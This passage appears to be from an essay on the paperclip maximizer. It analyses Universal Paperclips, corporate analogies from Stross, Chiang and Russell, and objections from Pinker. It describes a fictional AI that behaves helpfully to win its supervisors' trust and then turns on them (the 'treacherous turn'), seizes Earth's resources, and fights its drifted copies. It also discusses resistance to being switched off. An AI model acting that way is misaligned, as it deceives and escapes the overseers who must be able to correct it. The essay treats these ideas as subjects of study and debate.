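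Wired reported that 450,000 people played the game in its first 11 days. The *2017* instalment of the history 50 Years of Text Games gives a later total of two million, apparently for the end of 2018, without citing a source. That total is plausible, since the game was popular enough to get a paid phone version, but it is less reliable than Wired's. Either figure is probably far larger than the number of people who read Clippy's comments on LessWrong.

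### A genre that began as a joke

*Universal Paperclips* is an incremental game, also called a clicker or idle game, in which the player makes a number grow and spends it to make it grow faster. The genre owes much to parody. *Cow Clicker* (2010), by the games scholar Ian Bogost, mocked Facebook games by giving players a cow they could click once every six hours. More than 50,000 people played it within a few months, many of them sincerely. Lantz remembers telling Bogost how to make it more fun, and Bogost replying that this would defeat the purpose.

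Lantz liked clicker games partly because other designers considered them garbage. In GamesBeat's *This clicker game lets you take over the world with paper clips*, he says he loved one called *Kittens Game* and wanted to make a smaller game with the same overlapping systems. In Y Combinator's podcast *Frank Lantz* (2018), he says he had already sat down to design a clicker game when he thought of Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's thought experiment and saw that it was "a perfect fit".

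Bostrom's scenario suited the clicker genre well because clicker games already tended to end with the player consuming the universe. Pacific Standard's *Clicker Games, Capitalism, and the End of Work* describes two examples. In *Cookie Clicker*, players can buy a device that turns antimatter into cookies, and in *Clicking Bad*, a game about selling crystal meth, they can convert whole planets into the drug. Someone who knew these games could take a universe full of paperclips as the usual joke. Lantz's use of the scenario is clearest in the human supervisors, the machine's disloyal copies and the ending, which a game about cookies or meth doesn't need.

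### From a button to a monopoly

The game opens with a counter at zero and a button marked "Make Paperclip". Each click turns an inch of wire into a paperclip priced at 25 cents. A lower price attracts more buyers. The player spends the income on wire, marketing and AutoClippers, which make paperclips automatically.

Growth is exponential when machines earn the money to buy more machines. If each machine earned enough in a minute to buy another, for example, one machine would become two after a minute, four after two minutes and 1,024 after ten. In the game, each AutoClipper costs more than the last, so this growth soon slows. The player then needs upgrades that speed up all the existing machines.

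These upgrades come from research, which becomes available after 2,000 paperclips, when the game displays the message "Trust-Constrained Self-Modification enabled". The machine's human supervisors show their trust by awarding points, each of which can be exchanged for a processor or a unit of memory. Processors generate "operations", which research projects use up. Each unit of memory lets the machine hold 1,000 operations. Once the memory is full, the idle processors produce a second resource, "creativity". A third, "yomi", comes from running tournaments between simple strategies from game theory.

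The Universal Paperclips Wiki, which fans of the game maintain, lists the price and effect of each project. The jumps in output get much larger as the game goes on:

| Project | Price | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Improved AutoClippers | 750 operations | AutoClippers work 25 per cent faster |
| Catchy Jingle | 4,500 operations, 45 creativity | Marketing becomes twice as effective |
| Hadwiger Clip Diagrams | 6,000 operations | AutoClippers gain a further 500 per cent |
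| MegaClippers | 12,000 operations | The player can buy machines worth 500 AutoClippers each |
| Quantum Foam Annealment | 15,000 operations | Each spool holds 1,000 per cent more wire |
| Full Monopoly | $10 million, 3,000 yomi | Public demand rises tenfold |
| Drone flocking: collision avoidance | 80,000 operations | Drones become 100 times as effective |
| Hyperspeed Factories | 85,000 operations | Factories become 1,000 times as productive |
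| Self-correcting Supply Chain | 1 sextillion paperclips | Each added factory multiplies every factory's output by 1,000 |

After the last of these purchases, two more factories make every factory a million times as productive.

Computing power also brings increasing returns. *50 Years of Text Games* prints part of the program, in which a machine with *n* processors produces creativity at a rate of log₁₀(*n*) × *n*^1.1 + *n* − 1. Ten processors give a rate of about 21.6 and twenty give about 54.1, so this doubling multiplies the rate by about two and a half. Players quickly learn to buy processors early, even if they have never heard of recursive self-improvement.

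### A hundred points of trust

Supervisors award a point of trust whenever total production passes a milestone: 3,000 paperclips, then 5,000, 8,000, 13,000, 21,000 and so on. Each milestone is the sum of the previous two, or about 1.6 times the one before, so at constant output each point would take longer to earn than the last. The day after the announcement, a player complained in *Play as an AI who makes paperclips* (2017), a MetaFilter discussion, that his milestones were now 30 minutes apart.

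The player therefore looks for other ways to gain people's trust. A limerick earns one point, as does work on each of two geometry problems. Another point comes from "Coherent Extrapolated Volition", Yudkowsky's name for a proposal that a superintelligence should do what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. The project requires 500 creativity, 20,000 operations and 3,000 yomi, and it unlocks four others worth far more points. A cure for male baldness earns 20 points, a solution to global warming 15, world peace 12 and a cure for cancer 10. Contributors to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, point out that the supervisors apparently care more about baldness than about cancer.

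These four projects supply 57 of the 100 points the machine needs. If it is still short, it can offer its supervisors "a small gift" of $500,000 for one more point, and the price doubles each time. Nine gifts cost $255.5 million in total, and by then the machine has usually made a fortune on the stock market.

With 100 points the player can release the HypnoDrones, described in the project list as "autonomous aerial brand ambassadors". The screen flashes, and a message says that all of Earth's resources are now available for making paperclips. Prices, customers, supervisors and money disappear from the display. According to the fans' guide, a relaxed player takes three to five hours to get this far, and an expert takes less than one.

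### The Earth, then everything else

The game now lists the planet as 6 octillion grams (6 × 10^27) of "available matter", roughly the Earth's real mass. Harvester drones collect the matter, wire drones turn it into wire, factories turn the wire into paperclips, and solar farms provide the power. The player buys all of this equipment with paperclips, starting with 100 million for the first factory, because the machine has learned to build equipment out of them.

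One screen reproduced in 50 Years of Text Games shows 2,296 harvester drones collecting 4.8 quadrillion grams a second. At that rate the Earth would last about 39,000 years, but multipliers of 100 and 1,000 shorten this to a playable length. The drones also replace the supervisors as a source of computing power. The player can use a slider to make them think instead of work, which produces "gifts" that can be exchanged for processors and memory, as trust was earlier.

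Leaving the planet requires 5 octillion paperclips, 120,000 operations and a large store of energy. The player then launches probes that copy themselves. Each probe uses 100 quadrillion paperclips, and the player divides a limited number of points among eight abilities, including speed, exploration, self-replication, protection from hazards and combat. The swarm dies out if it replicates too slowly, but a successful one grows very fast. Another of the reproduced screens shows 77.6 octillion descendants of 2,385 launched probes, equivalent to about 85 doublings, which have explored less than 0.007 per cent of the universe.

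Some of the copies stop pursuing the goal of making paperclips, which the game calls "value drift". The risk rises with each point the player gives the probes. The same screen lists 5.9 octillion probes lost to drift, about one in 13 of all the descendants. When there are a million "Drifters", they begin to attack, and the player has to arm the loyal probes and fight a war shown only as casualty figures and a small window of moving specks.

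After the machine has used up all the matter in the universe, the Emperor of Drift sends it a message on behalf of the defeated copies, the Drifters. The Emperor offers it exile in a new universe, where it can keep making paperclips, if it leaves the remains of the old one to them. If the player accepts, the game restarts with a small advantage, such as 10 per cent more demand. If the player refuses, value drift ends permanently, and the player can dismantle the probes, drones, factories, processors and memory for the last traces of wire. The panels vanish one by one until only the original button is left, with roughly a hundred inches of wire to make into paperclips by hand.

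The counter stops at 30 septendecillion, a 3 followed by 55 zeros. According to TV Tropes, that many paperclips, at about one gram each, would match the mass of the observable universe. JavaScript stores whole numbers exactly only up to about nine quadrillion, and adding 1 to a number as large as the final total would leave it unchanged. Lantz had to write code that overwrites individual digits on the screen so that the last few clicks appear to increase the total.

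### What the player learns by playing

The player wants money, processors, trust and matter only because they lead to more paperclips. Players don't need this explained, because it is how they make progress. It is clearest in how readily they give each resource up. For example, a player who has spent hours adjusting prices loses the whole business when releasing the HypnoDrones, and doesn't miss it.

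An essay in Vice explicitly links the game to Omohundro, remarking that people who play games already know his drives because they pursue efficiency and growth in everything from *Civilization* to *Kim Kardashian: Hollywood*. Of Bostrom's five instrumental goals, the game covers intelligence, technology and resources from the beginning. Preserving its goals comes up late, in the war on the Drifters. Survival hardly comes up until the end, when the machine takes itself apart because its own body is the only remaining source of wire. Unlike an animal with an instinct for survival, a machine that values survival only as a means to making paperclips would do this as soon as it was worth more as wire.

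A real maximizer might not refuse the Emperor, even though refusing can seem the more single-minded choice. The essay in Vice treats acceptance as a betrayal, in which the machine gives up its goal so that it can keep enjoying the pursuit. But refusing yields relatively few extra paperclips, whereas a new universe might yield another 30 septendecillion. A machine should accept if it believed the offer, counted paperclips wherever they were and expected the Drifters to leave the existing ones alone. It should refuse if it thought the Emperor was lying, or if the new world was only a simulation and simulated paperclips didn't count.

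The orthogonality thesis is built into the rules, since the player never finds out why the goal is paperclips and can't change it. Lantz uses the player as an example of an intelligent agent absorbed in an arbitrary goal. "You're not stupid, you're intelligent," he told Y Combinator. This is a good reply to people who think a brilliant machine would notice that paperclips aren't worth the trouble, because the player notices this and keeps playing anyway.

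Players of Universal Paperclips want paperclips only as long as making them is fun. One member of MetaFilter converted the whole planet into paperclips, discovered that the universe came next, and wrote "This thing has no end. Screw it." A paperclip maximizer could not get bored in this way. The game shows people what it is like to pursue a pointless goal cleverly, but not what it is like to care about nothing else.

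The trust projects illustrate the thesis more exactly. The machine must understand human values extremely well to bring about world peace or work out what humanity would want on reflection, and it uses this understanding to get more processors. In the game, the machine becomes dangerous by understanding its makers, though many people assume that a dangerous AI would have to misunderstand them.

### Where the game departs from Bostrom

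Lantz's machine starts out as an employee. It runs a business, answers to supervisors and begs them for wire if it goes bankrupt, so it resembles the factory manager in Bostrom's 2014 book more than the machine in his 2003 paper. Lantz doesn't depict any mistake by programmers, but players tend to imagine that the machine was given a careless order. A joke on TV Tropes, for instance, is that the machine's creators forgot to mention minor constraints such as preserving human life. Yudkowsky objects to this lesson about better instructions.

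The takeover also differs from the usual story, in which the machine improves its own intelligence until nobody can stop it. In the game it can't add a processor without permission, so it has to gain power by being helpful. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls this strategy the "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and acts on its real goal once it is strong enough. Lantz says in PCGamesInsider.biz's *Going where no clicker game has gone before* that he had this in mind from the start. The machine would prove its loyalty with a cure for cancer and world peace, then "throw all of it under the bus" as soon as it could. None of the ten press versions includes the treacherous turn, which is a reason good behaviour under supervision might not be reassuring.

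The game leaves out Bostrom's off switch. Nobody tries to turn the machine off or doubts its motives, so the player never has a defensive reason to harm people. The other reason, that human bodies contain useful atoms, is only implied. After the HypnoDrones are released, the planet becomes raw material, and the on-screen text doesn't mention its inhabitants. Vice's *This Game About Paperclips Will Make You Ponder the Apocalypse*, a short notice separate from the essay, fills the gap by explaining that "our bodies are made out of matter and so are paperclips". Omitting the deaths fits the machine's indifference, but a player who isn't thinking about people may not realise that any have died.

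The Drifters are Lantz's largest addition, and they come closest to the lesson Yudkowsky says he originally intended. The machine designs its probes to make paperclips, but some end up with aims that nobody chose. This is inner misalignment, with the player in the position of the human makers. The game uses the same word, "trust", for what the supervisors give the machine and what the player gives the probes, and the result is similar.

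The enemies, called Drifters, are the player's own former probes, which is easy to miss. PCGamesInsider.biz's interviewer, who finished the game and then discussed it with Lantz, wrote that the probes defeat "other galactic races". Two players on MetaFilter said it took them a long time to work out what Drifters were. The game also makes some drift unavoidable for a player who wants capable probes. A careful maximizer might prefer to solve the problem of drift before it released anything that could copy itself, since on Bostrom's account few things would matter more to it.

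### What Lantz wanted players to feel

Lantz compares games to paintings. People look at things all day without noticing that they are looking, but a painting can absorb them, and they may then step back and think about how looking works. He believes a game can do the same for pursuing goals. He told Y Combinator that he wanted to make something that "truly hypnotizes you", with the player's consent, but also wanted the player to lean back and wonder what else in life is like this. The interviewer suggested checking a bank balance, and Lantz added Twitter.

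He also wanted to make exponential growth tangible. People have poor intuitions about it, he told GamesBeat, but a good clicker game lets them hold such patterns in their hands "and feel the weight of them". Readers of the usual paperclip scenario have to accept a leap from one factory to the whole of space in a single sentence, while players spend hours getting there, through steps that each follow from the one before. They also learn that the Earth's 6 octillion grams make up only about one part in five octillion of the final total.

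Playing the game gives people a sense of what explosive growth is like, but it could also mislead them about whether such growth is realistic. Lantz chose the multipliers to make the game enjoyable, and there is no physical or economic reason to expect that adding one factory would make every other factory a thousand times as productive.

In remarks from the weeks after the release, Lantz treated the paperclip maximizer as worth thinking about but did not claim that anything like it would happen. He told GamesBeat that he had followed the debate about AI safety "with a lot of interest", and told PCGamesInsider.biz that he would love the game to contribute to it as "playable philosophy". He considered the relationship between what people can do and what they should do highly relevant to where humanity is heading.

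### Thinking like the machine

The fullest scholarly treatment, Schmalzer's *The Ontology of Incremental Games* (2019), argues that the genre makes players think like a computer. Schmalzer observes that in most games the story hides the code. Players of *Super Mario Bros.*, for example, see a plumber and turtles. *Universal Paperclips* casts the player as a computer, so its story matches its code. The player follows the same rule as the fictional AI, making paperclips because that is what one does in the game.

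Schmalzer draws on the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's study of slot-machine gamblers, who describe a trance they call the "machine zone". Their worries and even their awareness of their bodies fade, and they no longer know whether they or the machine is in control. He thinks incremental games produce a similar state because the numbers rise faster and faster, so the excitement never has time to wear off. The player also has less to do as the game progresses, and the numbers keep growing even when nobody is at the desk.

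The most useful part of his analysis for the paperclip scenario concerns the display. The screen lists only what helps the machine make paperclips, so humanity appears as a percentage labelled "Public Demand" and a score labelled "Trust". When the machine no longer needs either, both disappear. A written account can state that the machine gives no weight to human life, while the game has players rely on a display that omits human life from the start, and many of them won't notice until later, if at all.

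Schmalzer admits that the player's identification with the machine is incomplete, because the buttons and English labels, which a real computer would not need, remind players that they are outside it. His evidence is a close reading of the game, supported by headlines in which reviewers called it addictive. This makes a good case for what the design encourages, but he did not study players, and it is unclear how well someone in a trance would learn philosophy.

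Yudkowsky seems to have thought the method worked. 50 Years of Text Games quotes his comment in Wired that the game excelled at making people understand what it is like to be something "very, very, very not human". The game includes a paperclip factory, and a few months later he complained to Sam Harris about versions of the thought experiment that include one. The two opinions are compatible, since a player can get a sense of an alien mind from a story that is wrong about how such a mind would come to exist.

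An essay in Vice instead treats the game as a meditation on optimisation, in which people who pursue any goal hard enough destroy what made it worth pursuing. The writer felt "fear and grief" while dismantling the machine at the end, and vertigo and guilt over the last few inches of wire. The essay concludes that all goals are self-defeating because the fuel eventually runs out.

This is a moving account of playing the game, but it describes the player's position rather than the machine's. By its own standard the machine has succeeded completely, because the universe contains as many paperclips as it could. The grief is that of a human player who had grown fond of the drones. The difference between the player's grief and the machine's success may be the most useful part of the ending for understanding orthogonality, though the essay treats the ending as wisdom about human desire.

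### The rival reading

Many reviewers thought the game was about capitalism, or about people who can't stop clicking. Pacific Standard's critic calls clicker games "compelling without being any fun" and says they work the brain's reward system through what designers call a compulsion loop, and imitate capital's tendency to increase itself. The critic adds that Bostrom didn't need to invent his machine, because corporations already behave like one. *Bostrom's Basilisk*, an essay for the digital art organisation Rhizome, calls the thought experiment itself "a horror story about accumulation".

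The opening hours support this interpretation. The player cuts prices, buys out a competitor called Global Fasteners, speculates on the stock market and bribes officials. When PCGamesInsider.biz's interviewer put a version of this reading to Lantz, he said he thought "all of those themes are in there", although he had not set out to deliver a particular message.

The later hours of the game don't fit well with reading it as a satire of greed. A business that wants profit needs customers, but this one abolishes customers, prices and money as soon as it can get wire without them. The writer in Rhizome noticed an early sign of this, that players have to retrain themselves to maximise paperclips rather than wealth. A player who keeps the price high to make more money will fall behind, because money is only a means of making paperclips. Pacific Standard's critic describes the probes fighting on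 for ever after the counter has stopped, and seems not to have reached the final choice.

As for compulsion, it is hardly a rival to Lantz's purpose, because the player's own compulsion is his model of the machine. The difficulty is a practical one. A critic quoted in 50 Years of Text Games asked whether manipulative mechanics can ever succeed as a commentary on themselves. Lantz's answer was to leave out the features that let other games exploit people. The browser version is free, it offers nothing to buy and doesn't pester players to recruit their friends, and it ends. (The advertising for the paid phone version nevertheless promised "You won't be able to stop".)

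Rhizome's writer also doubts the scenario and questions how likely it is that an AI capable of all this would still be unable to interpret what its creators intended. The machine in the game can interpret human intentions, as its work on humanity's extrapolated wishes shows. The writer also objects that so intelligent a machine would see the value of a mind unlike its own and would rather harness humanity than eradicate it. The game does begin with the machine harnessing people, but they are worth cultivating only until it has better sources of wire and processors.

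### What players took away

In the MetaFilter discussion, which began within a day of the announcement, most players talked about how to win. They traded advice on when to buy wire (at $15), regretted buying processors when they needed memory, and explained the quantum computer to one another. One wondered whether the creativity counter was a hint that he should quit his job.

A few comments are closer to what Lantz hoped for. One player was amazed at how easily the game took people from wanting to sell paperclips to wanting to convert all the matter on Earth, "including those people, presumably". Another, having mined the entire planet, asked, "What is the lesson again?" A third got "genuine chills" on discovering that the Drifters were minds that had stopped wanting paperclips, yet had taken on the machine's loyalties so thoroughly that they now mentally pumped a fist whenever the swarm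 annihilated them.

Reviewers varied in the same way. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Paperclips is a scary clicker game about an ambitious AI* made a Clippy joke, "It looks like you're trying to enslave humanity", and praised the game's "sinister and funny underbelly". The short notice in Vice named orthogonality but conflated it with the separate point that human bodies are usable matter. How-To Geek's *a clicker game about paperclips changed how i think about gaming* described how the writer came to see merit in clicker games after previously sneering at them.

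People who post comments or write reviews are not typical players, and those who already knew about Bostrom would have recognised the argument whether or not the game conveyed it. A count of 450,000 or two million players measures only how many people played. Finding out what the game taught them would require asking players about AI before and after they played, and comparing them with people who had only read the story.

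Lantz himself was cautious about this. When Y Combinator's host asked whether the average player takes away the lessons he hopes games can teach, Lantz replied, "Maybe I'm painting a picture of something that's not really happening." He said he wanted it to happen.

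## The paperclip maximizer as a picture of companies

Some reviewers read *Universal Paperclips* as a satire of capitalism, which is close to a broader argument that corporations are already paperclip maximizers. Two science fiction writers made versions of this argument in December 2017, two months after the game came out. Charles Stross, the only one of the two to mention paperclips, argued that companies are an early, slow form of artificial intelligence, and that people can learn from them how later forms will behave. Ted Chiang argued that technologists who fear a single-minded machine are describing their own firms.

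### Companies as slow machines

In his talk *Dude, you broke the Future!*, given at a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross said that AI had appeared by 1844 at the latest, as the "very old, very slow" AIs known as corporations. That year, a British law let anyone register a company for a fee, without a royal charter or an act of Parliament. He read out an eighteenth-century definition of a corporation as many individuals united in one body that outlives them and can act in some respects as a person. He then asked whether it sounded like software. A company can replace any employee with another, or with a program, much as a body replaces its cells.

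Stross then turned to Elon Musk, who runs several technology companies and has what Stross called an "obsessive fear" of the paperclip maximizer. Stross described it as a machine that can improve itself but can't change its goal, and that tries to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips. (Bostrom's machine could change its goal but has no reason to, and it doesn't stop at metal.) Stross said Musk should look at his own companies. Tesla maximises batteries, since an electric car is a battery with wheels and seats. SpaceX maximises payloads in orbit, and SolarCity maximised solar panels. Beneath these open goals, he argued, every company has the same hidden goal of bringing in revenue. A company that earns nothing goes bust or is taken over by a bigger one, so revenue is as vital to it "as breathing is to us mammals".

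The comparison with breathing suggests that revenue is an instrumental goal, although Stross calls it the company's paperclip goal, which makes it sound like a final one. Animals breathe to stay alive, and on his account companies earn money for the same reason. Firms need revenue whether they sell batteries, rockets or beer, so Musk's three companies are a good real-life illustration of instrumental convergence.

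An audience member asked Stross whether he meant that companies were literally AIs. "Almost literally," he replied, citing the Chinese room, the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment about a person who answers questions in Chinese by following rules without understanding the language. Stross sees little difference between a box where software produces the answers and one where people do.

Stross does not expect a superintelligence. He calls belief in a coming leap to one "a warmed-over Christian heresy" and worries instead about the software that companies already use to hold people's attention. His last example is an imaginary phone app that trains its users to obey instructions and then rewards them for mob violence. The developer has no political cause and is just a paperclip maximizer, "and you are the paper", Stross told the audience.

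### Chiang's strawberry fields

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017), an essay for BuzzFeed, begins with an example that Musk gave to Vanity Fair. An AI assigned to pick strawberries redesigns itself to do the job better and eventually destroys civilisation to cover the Earth in strawberry fields. The argument is the same as the one about paperclips, and using strawberries instead makes it a little easier to see that the choice of object doesn't matter.

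Chiang thinks technologists believe this story because they work for companies that behave this way. He says every start-up would like to grow exponentially and destroy its competitors until it has a monopoly. He rejects the theory that companies spread fear of AI to distract people from what they do with users' data, because Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, would have had the most to gain from such a trick and was "pretty complacent" about AI. Chiang accepts that the fears are sincere, but thinks they show that the people who have them cannot "conceive of moderation as a virtue".

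Boing Boing (2017) reported that Stross, too, thought technology leaders were projecting their fears of their own businesses onto computers. But in the talk, Stross only calls Musk's alarm "mirror blind", meaning that Musk overlooks the resemblance. He doesn't explain where the alarm came from.

Chiang's direct argument against the scenario is that the idea of superintelligence is so vague that one could as easily imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician that spends all its time proving theorems too abstract for humans to follow. But in Bostrom's Riemann hypothesis example, an AI working on a mathematical problem causes a catastrophe by seeking more computing power, and Chiang doesn't explain why his mathematician would be content with the computers it was given.

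Chiang also used to find it odd that a machine could solve problems no human can and yet never step back to ask whether its plan was a good idea. Then he noticed that companies lack this capacity, which he calls insight. The people who run them presumably have it, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. This weakens his original objection, because it shows that an organisation can fail to act on wisdom its own people have. The cause would have to be different in a machine. A company that holds back loses out to its competitors, whereas the paperclip maximizer has no competitors and carries on because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. Chiang still expects that a superintelligent AI "ought to realize" that strawberry fields are in nobody's interest, its own included. This contradicts the orthogonality thesis, since the machine's only interest is in strawberries.

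### Where companies resemble the machine

A paperclip maximizer maximizes one quantity, but writers who compare it with companies disagree about which quantity a company maximizes. Stross names revenue and shareholder returns, while Chiang names market share. These can conflict, as in Stross's example of Uber, which he says subsidised its drivers to put rival taxi firms out of business. Stross also concedes that companies have several aims at once, including profit, new markets and whatever the person in charge wants. An agent with several aims has less reason to push any one of them to an extreme.

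The resemblance is closer in how resources are gathered. Cars need fuel, so someone must control the land above the oil, and Stross traces a permanent army in Iraq to this need. Cars also need roads, spread-out suburbs and laws that favour drivers, so carmakers pay lobbyists. Nobody at a car company values pipelines or lobbying for their own sake. Stross admits that carmakers alone are not a pure maximizer, and he sees the outline of one only when he adds oil companies, road builders and insurers. But these businesses have no common plan, unlike Bostrom's machine, which plans every step around a single goal.

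Companies also resist control. Stross considers regulators the main check on them and describes two ways this check fails. People from an industry may end up running the agency that supervises it, as when a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon became head of the American communications regulator. Rules may also come too late. European rules on cookie notices, meant to warn people that websites were tracking them, took effect in 2011, when sites already had other ways to track visitors. Chiang hears the same defiance in AI forecasters who insist that an off button wouldn't work. Still, companies often come to an end. By Stross's figures, the typical lifespan of a firm in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20, largely because companies take one another over.

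The best evidence for the analogy is the harm that companies do without intending it. Road accidents kill about one and a quarter million people a year, according to a World Health Organization figure that Stross quotes, though no carmaker intends these deaths. O'Reilly's *Maximizing paper clips* applies his comparison to financial software and argues that a malfunction, such as the "flash crash" of 2010, is less dangerous than software that works properly and maximises short-term shareholder value while ignoring everything else.

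Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gives an example that also illustrates orthogonality. In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, he observes that Facebook in a sense "knows" that people enjoy meaningful relationships offline, because it consists of people who know it. But the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. Readers who find it hard to believe that a machine could understand human values and ignore them may more easily believe it of a company they use every day.

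### Where the comparison fails

In the 2003 paper that introduced the paperclip maximizer, Bostrom also rejected the idea that companies are superintelligences. He writes that corporations and the scientific community can do things no individual can, but that they are not "sufficiently integrated" to count as intellects, and that in many fields they do much worse than a single person. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community".

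Bostrom's definition leaves open what a superintelligence is made of and would allow for one made of cultured brain tissue, so his reason for excluding companies is not that they are made of people. Stross's appeal to the Chinese room therefore doesn't answer him. Even if it makes no difference whether people or circuits follow the rules, a company still thinks slowly and its departments often work against each other. Outsiders have time to notice what it is doing and respond. Stross relies on this difference himself when he warns that the law copes even worse with software that changes faster than courts and parliaments can act.

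A company also depends on people in a way that the paperclip maximizer doesn't. Money has value only while other people accept it, so a company that killed everyone would have no revenue. A commenter in the MetaFilter discussion *Dude you broke the future* (2018) objected similarly that companies exist among other companies and a wider society and can adapt to what they learn from outside, whereas the maximizer's goal has no connection to anybody else. This dependence on other people gives a company a reason to keep its customers alive and solvent, but much less reason to protect people who will never be customers, such as those who live downstream from a factory.

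The law can change what is profitable for a company. Stross credits government rules for seat belts and crumple zones, which made cars far safer without reducing carmakers' desire to sell them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell went further in a series of talks for the BBC. According to the summary in *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*, he thought it silly to blame corporations for maximising profit when "we're the ones who wrote the rules". People can rewrite those rules, though lobbyists make it difficult, whereas nobody in the paperclip story can change the machine's goal once the machine is strong enough to stop them.

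### Opposite conclusions from one analogy

Chiang would rather people dealt with the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon than with superintelligence. He finds it ironic that technologists hope to give machines good values when society has failed to do so for companies. In his 2023 New Yorker essay, *Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?*, he writes that the real doomsday scenario is "A.I.-supercharged corporations" destroying the environment and the working class for shareholder value, rather than a machine making paperclips. NAB Amplify quotes his next sentence, in which he gives capitalism the paperclip machine's most famous trait and says it will do whatever it takes "to prevent us from turning it off".

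Alexander agreed that companies resemble superintelligences, since both would be non-human systems that optimise for something, but he thought Chiang had drawn the wrong conclusion from this. He pointed out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, and nobody concludes from the existence of stars that fusion power is impossible. He also disputed the claim that the fear came from Silicon Valley. Bostrom was at Oxford, and Alexander believed that Yudkowsky was living in Chicago at the time. This weakens Chiang's psychological explanation, which works only if the people who invented the scenario, and not just the billionaires who repeated it, modelled it on their own businesses.

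Several of Alexander's readers thought he had missed the point because Chiang's subject was capitalism and AI was only his way into it. That is true of most of the essay, but Chiang also writes that the technologists' fears need not "reflect a real threat", and the resemblance between companies and machines can't establish that. If anything, a society that struggles to control companies, which are slow and divided, has more reason to worry about machines that act quickly and with a single aim.

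*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) defines an agent as anything that perceives and acts, which includes corporations and even thermostats. Russell argues that catastrophe requires only a highly competent machine and people who are bad at stating exactly what they want. The machine doesn't need malice, or consciousness from which it might develop its own aims. In a Financial Times interview reprinted in the NZ Herald, he asks readers to think of the fossil fuel industry as an AI system with the fixed objective of maximising profit. He says the industry "has won" because it is "a sort of a superintelligent entity" that has outwitted the rest of humanity.

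The industry doesn't meet Bostrom's definition, and Russell's "sort of" is a large qualification, but his argument doesn't depend on the exaggeration. If an industry with ordinary human abilities can do serious damage while pursuing a target that people set for it, a more capable system with an equally careless target could presumably do more. The example supports only the worry about outer misalignment. Since people chose the profit target, it isn't evidence that a machine might acquire a goal nobody chose. A closer corporate parallel to that would be a manager who learns to pursue bonuses or prestige instead of the shareholders' interests.

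Stross's view is between Chiang's and Russell's. He dismisses superintelligence, as Chiang does, but he uses the history of companies to predict how software will behave. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* recommended his talk for this reason, as a template for economists and technologists who want to think about non-human minds. Seven years later, Mishra (2025) was still introducing readers to the comparison in *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers*.

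All these versions give up one advantage of the original, which is that readers have no feelings about paperclips. They do have feelings about money, and when they hear about a company that harms people for profit, they will naturally think of greed. Chiang and Stross encourage this by naming billionaires. The story then has a villain, which the original did not, and readers may conclude that better people in charge would solve the problem.

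### AI as the paperclip

In *Is AI the Paperclip?*, the technology writer Nicholas Carr casts AI as the paperclips and humanity as the maximizer, or at least the part of humanity that is using up the world's resources to build more AI. Carr thinks Bostrom's story works better as a fable than as a thought experiment, and that it is about "people making AIs". The essay appeared on his site New Cartographies no later than 13 February 2026, when Nielsen (2026) quoted it. The week before the essay appeared, Musk had announced that he was merging his AI company xAI into SpaceX and planned to expand into space and build "a sentient sun". Carr says this is exactly what Bostrom predicted.

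Bostrom made no such prediction. Carr's maximizer is also less single-minded than he suggests. Some people build AI to make money, others to cure diseases or to keep ahead of a rival, and they all want chips, electricity and land because these would help with any of those aims. The rush that Carr describes shows different goals leading to similar means, which is the half of Bostrom's argument that companies already illustrated best. His reversal doesn't remove the original danger either, because one of the systems that people build in such a hurry could still have the wrong goal.

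## Critics who call the scenario absurd, and the replies

Chiang and Carr used the paperclip story to criticize the people who build AI. Other critics think the story contradicts itself, because anyone clever enough to build such a machine would know better. The best known is Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, who at first took the paperclip example for a spoof. Some objections apply only to the example, while others, if correct, would undermine the orthogonality or instrumental convergence thesis.

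### Geniuses who forget to test

Pinker made his case in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), from which Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* is adapted. He groups the paperclips with similar stories, in which an AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town and an AI told to make people happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. He calls these scenarios "self-refuting" because they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe untested. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but can't understand a simple request.

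Pinker gave his best evidence about the engineers a year later in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he reports that deaths from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95 per cent since their highs in the first half of the twentieth century. Governments and engineers studied the accidents and changed their rules and designs. He sees no reason to think that engineers will suddenly drop this habit and give an untested machine control of the physical world.

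Stuart Russell answered Pinker directly in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* (2019). He observes that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how a system could fail and finding ways to prevent it. A story about a machine with a badly chosen goal is a warning of this kind, so Pinker is citing the success of past warnings as a reason to ignore a new one. Pinker's accident statistics also come from disasters that left people alive to learn from them, which Bostrom's malignant failures would not do.

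The two men debated the subject in 2020 for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Russell doubted that testing could give anyone much confidence in a machine more capable than its testers. Intel tested its Pentium chip on billions of calculations and still missed a fault that made some answers wrong. Someone testing a powerful AI would have to consider every way it could use the world to reach its goal.

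Pinker replied that this argument also works against superintelligence. If people and the physical world are too unpredictable for engineers to foresee every failure, a machine couldn't master them just by thinking either. It would have to run experiments, which take time. In his book he quotes the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that designs a faster processor in an instant but then needs somebody to manufacture it, in a plant that uses enormous amounts of energy and materials from all over the world.

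This is a good reply to the version of the story in which a machine conquers the world in an afternoon. It is less convincing against a slower version, because the machine can succeed without foreseeing everything if it finds one route that its testers missed.

Russell also gave an example of clever people choosing a bad goal. Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, had told him that somebody would have to be extremely stupid to put the wrong objective into a powerful system and deploy it worldwide. Russell asked whether he meant something like maximising clicks. LeCun said Facebook had stopped doing that years ago and, when asked why, answered that "it was the incorrect objective."

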